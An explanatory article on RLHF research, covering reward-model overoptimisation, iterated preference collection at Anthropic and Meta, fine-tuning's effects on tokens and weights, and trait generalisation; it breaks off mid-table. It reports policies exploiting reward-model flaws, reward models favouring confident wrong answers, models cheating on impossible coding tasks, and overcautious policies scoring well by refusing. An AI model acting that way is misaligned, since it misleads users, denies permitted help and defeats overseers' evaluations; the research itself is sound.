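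*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic repeated the cycle of feedback and retraining roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with a model of 52 billion weights about whatever they liked. At every turn they chose which of two replies to continue from, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. About 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. Anthropic vetted them on the quality of their writing rather than their choices, and its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

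The comparisons came in three tranches, each from a better model than the one before:

| Tranche | What the crowdworkers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to act as if it had just read sample conversations with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, usually writing 16 answers and showing the one a reward model scored highest | 52,000 | 2,000 |
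| Online | A succession of RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | None |

Anthropic called the last batch of data "online" because it trained a new reward model and a new policy in each round, though the word normally means updating one model continuously. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, which would have made the comparisons less varied too, so Anthropic had the crowdworkers use several versions of the model at the same time. This also let it compare the versions directly.

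### Whether the new comparisons helped

Bai and colleagues rated their models with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of comparisons, and one point of reward model score equals about 174 Elo points.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to models trained on only the first two tranches. But the online models had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one policy using the 44,000 base comparisons and another using roughly the same total, with about 15,000 from each tranche. All other settings were identical. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

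This rules out dataset size as the explanation, though it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which picks better answers without retraining the policy. The newer comparisons may also have come from better raters, since Bai and colleagues suspect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved during the project. The safest conclusion is that 44,000 comparisons are more useful when many of them are between good answers.

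Comparisons between better answers are also harder to learn from, because the differences are smaller. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly on the base data, 70% on the rejection sampling data and 67% on the online data.

Anthropic's project also shows how changing the training mix can alter behaviour that users would notice. Some earlier policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. In the harmfulness conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad replies and picked the *more* harmful of each pair. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but hardly ever saw a thoughtful reply to a difficult request, so a policy could score very well by declining. Anthropic partly fixed this by using a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

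### Why old comparisons go stale

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier model wrote. If the longer answer was usually better, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy trained against it will then write answers longer than any the raters saw, including some that are too long. The reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores because its data didn't show the length at which answers stop improving.

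To test when a reward model's flaws start to matter, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one and used the other only to check the results. The two models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 of its own answers. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, because the policy was exploiting quirks that the two models didn't share. Larger reward models were harder to exploit in this way than smaller ones.

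The test probably understates the problem, because two reward models trained on the same kind of data can share the same mistakes. In a stricter check, crowdworkers rated versions of the online policy from different points in training. The policy improved considerably, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used to calculate the predictions.

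For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. This is expected while the policy is still close to that model. If the policy moves a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in a direction that raises the reward, the reward rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The KL divergence grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, because it starts at its minimum of zero, where its slope is also zero. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

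That straight line describes the reward model's score, which may differ from what raters would think of the same answers. Measuring raters' opinions throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They took InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion weights, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised policies against the small models and recorded the gold score during training.

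The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fits the gold score under reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on things like the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

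$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The gold score falls back to its starting value when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. At that point the policy has moved $e$ (about 2.7) times as far as it had when the score peaked.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise in the reward model wastes some of the optimisation from the start, which lowers $\alpha$. The $\beta$ term mostly reflects answers unlike any in the reward model's data, and makes the curve turn down. A larger reward model has a smaller $\beta$. Using four times as much comparison data also improved the gold score substantially, whereas going through the same data four times made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing.

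The formula also gives an estimate of what repeated rounds are worth. Split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. Every round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$, and adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra gain is $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where a single run would peak, its gain is $\beta d$, so two rounds would increase the gain by 69% and five rounds by 161%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because they assume that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues offered both assumptions as simplifications and didn't test them. The drop in accuracy from 74% to 67% at Anthropic suggests that the task gets harder for later reward models. New rounds also don't remove the noise that lowers $\alpha$.

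Fresh data is still needed even with a strong KL penalty, because keeping the model close to its starting point avoids the fall in quality by giving up further improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Bai and colleagues set theirs so low that it typically reduced the reward by less than a tenth of a point, and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

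*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted those results too, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

How much could a developer gain by just collecting a bigger pile of comparisons at the start? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

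$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Moving the policy further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Beyond that, the gain depends on the data and grows extremely slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the logarithm, which raises the gain by about 41%. The derivation assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Repeated rounds break that assumption because each round uses earlier raters' preferences to produce better answers to compare.

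### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta used the same cycle on a larger scale for the chat version of Llama 2, whose weights it released publicly in July 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta collected 1,418,091 human preference comparisons in 14 weekly batches, an average of about 100,000 a week, compared with roughly 4,400 a week in Anthropic's online tranche. Later batches were generally larger, as Meta took on more annotators and they got faster. Meta used these data to train five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

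Meta collected fewer example answers and more comparisons than it had planned. It stopped at 27,540 examples after finding that the model trained on them often wrote answers as good as the annotators' own. Many on the team had preferred supervised training and distrusted reinforcement learning because they thought it was unstable, but they came to see it as highly effective for the money and time it took.

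Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, picked the better of two answers from different versions of the model, and marked how much better it was. Meta trained its reward model to leave a bigger gap between the two scores when the annotator had marked one answer "significantly better". This addresses a weakness of InstructGPT's reward model, whose scores hardly reflected how strongly people preferred one answer to another. The bigger gap improved predictions for clear-cut pairs, but making it too large worsened them for pairs of similar answers.

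Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. On Meta's own test data, the helpfulness model correctly predicted 80.7% of annotators' choices when they rated one answer significantly better, and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. Such close pairs became much more common in later batches as the chat model improved, so Meta's comparisons became less informative too.

Touvron and colleagues give the same reason as Anthropic for collecting fresh data: a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when it scores answers from a policy it wasn't trained on. Before training each new version, they gathered comparisons of answers from the latest one. As a safeguard, they also scored their models with a more general reward model trained on public data. They saw no sign that the two reward models' scores were diverging, and suspected that the repeated updates were the reason.

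Until V4, Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest, as if it were a human example. The smaller models were trained on the large model's best answers. Meta first used PPO after V4, on top of this fine-tuning. PPO ran for 200 to 400 rounds of about 330 seconds each for the largest model, or 18 to 37 hours in total. Collecting the human preferences took 14 weeks, so it limited how quickly Meta could train Llama 2 far more than PPO did.

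V3 learned only from answers that V2 had written, and it had more trouble than earlier versions with composing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all previous versions to the training data, which it says solved the problem, though it gives no figures. The change was unintended, but users of a public chatbot would have found that its poems had got worse.

Estimates of how much the five versions improved depend on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Because these reward models might favour a model trained to score well on them, Touvron and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it preferred the latest version more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators compared responses to about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. They preferred the largest Llama 2 model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called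 the rest ties. The human test used different prompts and didn't cover safety, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but judges closer to the training process tended to rate Llama 2 more favourably.

Meta continued the practice with Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), post-training went through six rounds, each with new preference data. Meta replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation and relied mainly on the most recent batches of comparisons. The rounds also reused the model's own output. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers didn't help, and could even make it worse, until Meta ran and tested the code and kept only the solutions that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model corrected them after seeing the error messages.

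### Updating after every 64 choices

If a weekly update beats a single large one, an even shorter cycle might do better. But Anthropic's method trains new models in every round, so more frequent rounds would require more computation. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper published in March, describes a method that avoids this by slightly adjusting the existing reward model and policy after every 64 comparisons. At the rate of Anthropic's online tranche, 64 comparisons would arrive about every two and a half hours.

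Each cycle goes like this:

1. The policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. A set of 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which of two answers a rater would choose. For every prompt, the program selects the pair on which their predictions vary most.
3. A rater chooses between the two answers.
4. The program updates the reward model with the 64 choices, and then updates the policy using the new reward model.

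The second step avoids wasting the rater's time. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because choosing between them reveals almost nothing. The most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

Earlier attempts at continuous updating tended to collapse after a certain number of batches. Asghari and colleagues' method raises the probability of the answer the reward model favours and lowers that of the other. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to both adjustments, which pushes the policy towards good answers slightly harder than away from bad ones.

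With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. "Offline" here means collecting all comparisons from the starting model, then training the reward model once and the policy once. At Meta's average pace, collecting 200,000 choices would take two weeks, and 20,000 would take a day and a half. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with this method would match a billion with offline RLHF, but this projection extends the curves well beyond their data.

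A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, made all of these choices in place of human raters and also judged the final results. The tenfold saving is therefore a solid result about learning the preferences of a large reward model. Human raters get tired and change their minds, and they may well be slower to choose between the hard pairs that this method picks out. The experiment also couldn't detect a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, since the same model would have marked those answers as wins.

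### Mistakes that raters don't catch

Fresh comparisons keep the reward model up to date on what raters prefer, but they don't correct for raters choosing something other than what they actually want. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves don't measure this error, because in their experiments the gold model was right by definition.

Anthropic told its crowdworkers to choose the more "helpful and honest" reply and reminded them that lying isn't helpful. Bai and colleagues didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers did little. They often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, even though clicking a link would have revealed this.

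The reward model learned similar preferences. On a separate set of test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it chose the better answer 86% of the time, but three of its errors stood out for their very high confidence. In all three, the better answer was an admission of ignorance and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One reply was an apology for not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The other, which the reward model strongly preferred, was a polished explanation that gave the number of electors as 270, when there are 538 and 270 is the number needed to win. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies themselves, so they may have been unlike anything in the reward model's training data, but a policy trained with this reward model would have had an incentive to bluff.

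Bai and colleagues didn't focus on honesty, and wrote that techniques other than pure human feedback might serve it better. They argued that the training stops penalising a model's errors once these become too subtle for raters to notice. RLHF raised their larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but the researchers still saw a lot of room for improvement.

Bai and colleagues also ran seven standard tests of language ability and knowledge. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF made the small models worse and made the large ones better on every test except TriviaQA, which measures recall of facts. They don't explain why the large models didn't improve on it. Conversational answers may lose marks on a test that expects a name or a date, as InstructGPT's probably did on similar tests. The model may also have learned little about trivia from the comparisons,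 since the people making them rarely looked anything up.

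## What fine-tuning changes: base and chat versions of the same model compared

RLHF made Anthropic's large models much more helpful in conversation but no better at trivia. This may be because fine-tuning adds very little knowledge and mostly changes which of a model's many possible responses it gives by default. That would also explain how a few days of training can change a chatbot so much.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. The researchers proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 example answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, without preference data or reinforcement learning.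 Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote another 200.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 58% of the time against Google's Bard, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. These percentages include ties, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time.

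A smaller experiment in the paper is more convincing. LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples, each with one request and one answer, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten longer test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations and trained again, the new version failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty conversations are far too few to teach a model from scratch how to follow a discussion, so LLaMA had probably learned most of that in pretraining.

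The chatbot comparison is weaker evidence because the other chatbots started from different base models than LIMA. It can't show how much RLHF would have added to LIMA. It also measured which answers people preferred, and people may prefer an answer for its format.

Format matters less when a task has a checkable answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 maths problems or 1,000 questions that take several steps to answer. The specialised models did far better on those tasks. A thousand problems probably don't teach a model much new mathematics, so the training could still be bringing out abilities the model already had. But those abilities include a way of working through a problem, which is more than style.

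### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and chat models token by token. They gave 1,000 prompts to the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 and had it always choose its most probable token. For each token in its answers, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly the base model ranked that token.

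The token the chat model chose was also the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions, and among its top three in 92.2%. The rest were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model would have chosen the same tokens for the breed's name, weight and length. Given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the answer by itself.

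Two more pairs of models gave similar results, though their chat versions were fine-tuned only on example answers. The numbers therefore reflect the effects of post-training in general and don't isolate those of RLHF.

They also make the two versions look more alike than a user would find them. At each position, the base model is given the chat model's text so far, so a disagreement at one token never affects the next. A base model writing alone would continue from its own choice. If it agreed with the chat model 77.7% of the time at every position, the two would write the same first ten tokens about 8% of the time ($0.777^{10}$). The real figure is probably lower, since Lin and colleagues found that the two models disagree most at the start of an answer. When GPT-3 responded to the moon landing prompt with another request, its first few tokens had already determined what kind of text would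 follow.

A small share of tokens can also greatly affect accuracy. A wrong year or a missing "not" may be a difference of one token in an answer of several hundred. Counting the changed tokens doesn't show whether the changes made the answer more or less true.

If the main difference is in tone and openings, a prompt might replace post-training. Lin and colleagues put three example answers and a system prompt before each request, without changing the base models' weights. On their 1,000 test instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat the fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. Meta had collected over a million human comparisons for Llama 2. The result is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a chatbot needs for ordinary requests. It fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, though customers then had to work out such prompts themselves.

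Refusals follow the same pattern in a more extreme form. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the Llama 2 chat model 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its responses start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for Google's Gemma base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had been trained to refuse, but both had learned enough from their training text to continue a refusal once it had begun.

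Qi and colleagues also measured how far into an answer the training changes the model's predictions. For each request, they fed both the base and chat versions a harmful answer written by another model, one token at a time. At each position, they calculated the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities. This measure uses the full set of probabilities, whereas Lin and colleagues' percentages depend only on a ranking. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

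Their explanation is that people who write example refusals don't begin by helping and then stop halfway, and that during reinforcement learning a policy that always opens with a refusal never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so the reward can't correct it. Different training data can change this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged preference training that reduced the probability of unsafe text throughout an answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the effect was 2.7 times as strong as with standard direct preference optimisation, averaged over three models.

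### Which weights change

Researchers can also compare the two versions by subtracting one's weights from the other's. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for publicly released models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning and related methods that train directly on preferences left 68.5 to 96.0% unchanged. GRPO, in the table, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

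| Model after training | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Direct preference optimisation | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Direct preference optimisation | 95.2% |

The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the network. In two cases, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but allowed only those weights to change. More than 90% of the weights ended up the same as after full training, and the test scores were as good or slightly better.

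Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while direct preference optimisation on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Reinforcement learning itself therefore wasn't the main reason most weights stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues reason that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to write.

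Much of this apparent stability came from rounding. The models' weights are stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008 to register. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the model performed identically but no longer had unchanged weights.

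Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured changes to both 16-bit and 32-bit weights in the same training runs. In an average update to a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, about 0.6% of the 16-bit weights changed, compared with over 99.4% of the 32-bit weights. Across four models with 8 to 671 billion weights, about 98% or more of the 16-bit weights stayed the same at each update. Reinforcement learning therefore changes nearly every weight, but mostly by amounts too small to alter the 16-bit copy.

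A more careful count still found that reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a fixed cut-off of 0.00001 is unreliable, because the gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grow with the size of the number. With a cut-off that allows for this, and on newer models, they found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The 36% figure came from a model trained for more than 3,000 steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the unchanged share shrinks as training goes on.

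Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. Five training runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer the overlap between runs was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. But training may not depend on those particular weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning restricted to a random 1% of the weights works as well as training all of them. So it would be wrong to picture RLHF as editing a small "behaviour module" inside the model.

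### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Training a model on a new task often damages its older abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much damage supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do for the same gain on the new task. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Because the results depend on the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between new and old abilities.

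Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as the model got better at the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same pattern across several datasets, model families and sizes.

The amount of change in the weights predicted this damage poorly. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, it explained 34 to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how Shenfeld and colleagues measured the weight change. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

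Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence low even without a penalty, because it works with answers the model already gives. Let $p(y)$ be the starting probability of each answer to a question, and let $P$ be the total probability of all the correct ones. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = -\log P + \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)/P}$$

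The last sum is also a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when $q(y) = p(y)/P$. The closest policy that is always right therefore keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Sampling answers from the model and keeping the correct ones produces this distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends up at the closest always-right policy the model can represent.

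Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. The closest policy that is always right uses A for 75% of its answers and B for 25%, and its divergence from the original model is $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92. If a teacher's example solutions all use method B, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards using B every time. That policy is also always right, but its divergence is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30, which is two and a half times as large.

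This means supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen examples should limit forgetting just as well as reinforcement learning. In the digit test, fine-tuning on the labels with the lowest possible divergence caused the least forgetting of any method tested. In a separate test on science questions, a method that only reinforced the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, which also penalises wrong ones.

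More recent work limits this claim. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a Qwen model's internal circuits, but it learned the new task more slowly and the divergence didn't fully predict forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five tasks in turn, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning badly damaged the models' performance on earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies used test material so old that the models had already seen it in pretraining, which would make it easier to retain.

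They also argue that the divergence should be measured on the old tasks, where forgetting happens. The divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the two are similar. InstructGPT's results fit this argument, since training on ordinary pretraining text preserved its old abilities better than a stronger KL penalty, which OpenAI calculated on customers' prompts. However, the newer experiments mostly used rewards for correct answers, while InstructGPT used a reward model trained on human preferences. Such a model can change a policy in ways whose effect on forgetting nobody has tested.

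### Can reinforcement learning build a new skill?

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the progress in maths and programming to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, even though the method might seem unable to teach a model anything new if it only reweights answers the model already gives.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It solves the whole problem about 1.2% of the time. Training that raises each step to 98% raises the success rate to 67%. By one standard this is selection, since the base model could already find the solution given a few hundred attempts. By another, the model has learned to solve the problem, since a user who asks only once will now usually get a correct solution.

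If the problem has 100 steps, a base model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in five billion attempts, so no realistic number of practice answers would include a success. At 98% a step, it succeeds 13% of the time. A model can reach 98% by practising on shorter problems, where successes are common enough to reinforce, and then applying the improved steps to longer ones. Real errors aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but the example shows how selection among familiar steps can produce an ability that the base model effectively lacked.

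A model can't work out an obscure person's date of birth by combining steps it has already learned, as it might when solving a reasoning problem. If it guessed the date and was rewarded, it would learn only that one date, and few preference datasets include checks of such facts. The selection hypothesis is therefore more plausible for factual knowledge than for reasoning. Post-training probably has less effect on which facts a model learns than on whether it responds with a guess, a hedged answer or "I don't know" when it hasn't learned the answer.

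### How widely a trained trait spreads

A developer can't train a chatbot on every situation it will meet, so it matters whether a trait such as honesty carries over to new situations. In June 2026 OpenAI published a large test of this, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. The researchers had a language model write realistic conversations that called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about risks. The conversations covered 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for grading the answer. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with this material. For comparison, they trained another model from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing, on the ordinary mix alone.

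The model with the trait training scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the training data. The evaluations covered topics such as deception, medical advice and cheating on programming tasks. Scores rose by 9.1 percentage points on average, and thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter version, all the trait conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this kind of transfer initially surprised them.

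In another comparison, the researchers kept the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement over the ordinary mix on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits significantly improved seven. Showing the model difficult situations wasn't enough to change how it handled them; the reward had to favour the trait itself. In RLHF, raters who simply pick the more helpful answer may not be rewarding the trait.

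Some of the improvement came with extra caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It did better on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user data, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points. OpenAI built many of the tests itself, and the same tendency to be honest may raise scores on tests that look unrelated.

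The researchers were hoping to find that shared tendency. They apply the selection hypothesis to character instead of format, on the idea that a base model can imitate many kinds of character and post-training selects one of them, the assistant. On this view, rewarding the assistant for honesty about medicine makes it a more honest character generally. Other researchers had already found that harmful training can spread too, since models trained to write insecure computer code can start to behave badly in unrelated situations.

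Anthropic's results were more mixed. Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), found that training a model on cases resembling a particular test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better, and nearly eliminated the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour also helped.

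The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's conversations and Kutasov and colleagues' ethical dilemmas both required weighing competing considerations, and training on either generalised more widely than training on one type of test. OpenAI's gains are also averages, and plenty of bad behaviour remained. After the health training, the model scored only 0.40 out of 1 for not cheating on the impossible programming tasks. Across OpenAI's earlier models, scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer who sees a model become more honest on one test has some reason to expect improvement elsewhere, but still has to test for it.

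## GPT-4 in 2023: before and after human feedback, and March against June

GPT-4 is one of the few commercial models whose developer has published results from before and after RLHF. OpenAI released it in March 2023 with a technical report that compared the base model with the finished one. In June OpenAI released a new version, and three outside researchers tested whether it had got worse. Unlike OpenAI, they had to rely on the models' answers alone, without knowing how the models had been trained.

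### Unchanged exam scores, fewer misconceptions

OpenAI gave both models the multiple-choice parts of exams such as the LSAT, for entry to US law schools, and the Advanced Placement (AP) tests that US high-school students take. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed a lot in both directions. AP Chemistry rose from 58% to 72%, for example, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90% to 77%. Chance probably explains some of these changes, because many of the exams are short. On the AMC 12, a maths contest with 25 questions, a rise from 20% to 32% meant three more right answers.

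Because the prompts included worked examples, the scores measure capability more than default behaviour, and on average post-training barely changed them. (The finished model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison covers post-training as a whole and not just RLHF.)

Post-training did improve GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, but the finished GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI put its accuracy at around 60%, against 30% for an unspecified earlier version. A base model is trained on popular myths as well as their corrections, and where people usually repeat the myth, the myth is a good prediction of the next words. Post-training can make the correction more probable without teaching the model a new fact, which would explain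 why the exam scores stayed the same.

Only part of this improvement came from raters' preferences. OpenAI also had GPT-4 look for hallucinations in its own answers and rewrite them, up to five times, until it found none. OpenAI then added the original and the rewrite to the reward model's training data as a worse and a better answer. These pairs trained the reward model to prefer answers that GPT-4 judged more accurate.

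### Measuring calibration

In the same report, OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4 was calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The test used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and took the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D as its confidence in that answer. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, but the match was clearly worse after post-training.

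The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and training makes it more confident without changing any of its answers:

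| Questions | Right | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easier ones | 54 (90%) | 90% | 99% |
| 40 harder ones | 20 (50%) | 50% | 70% |

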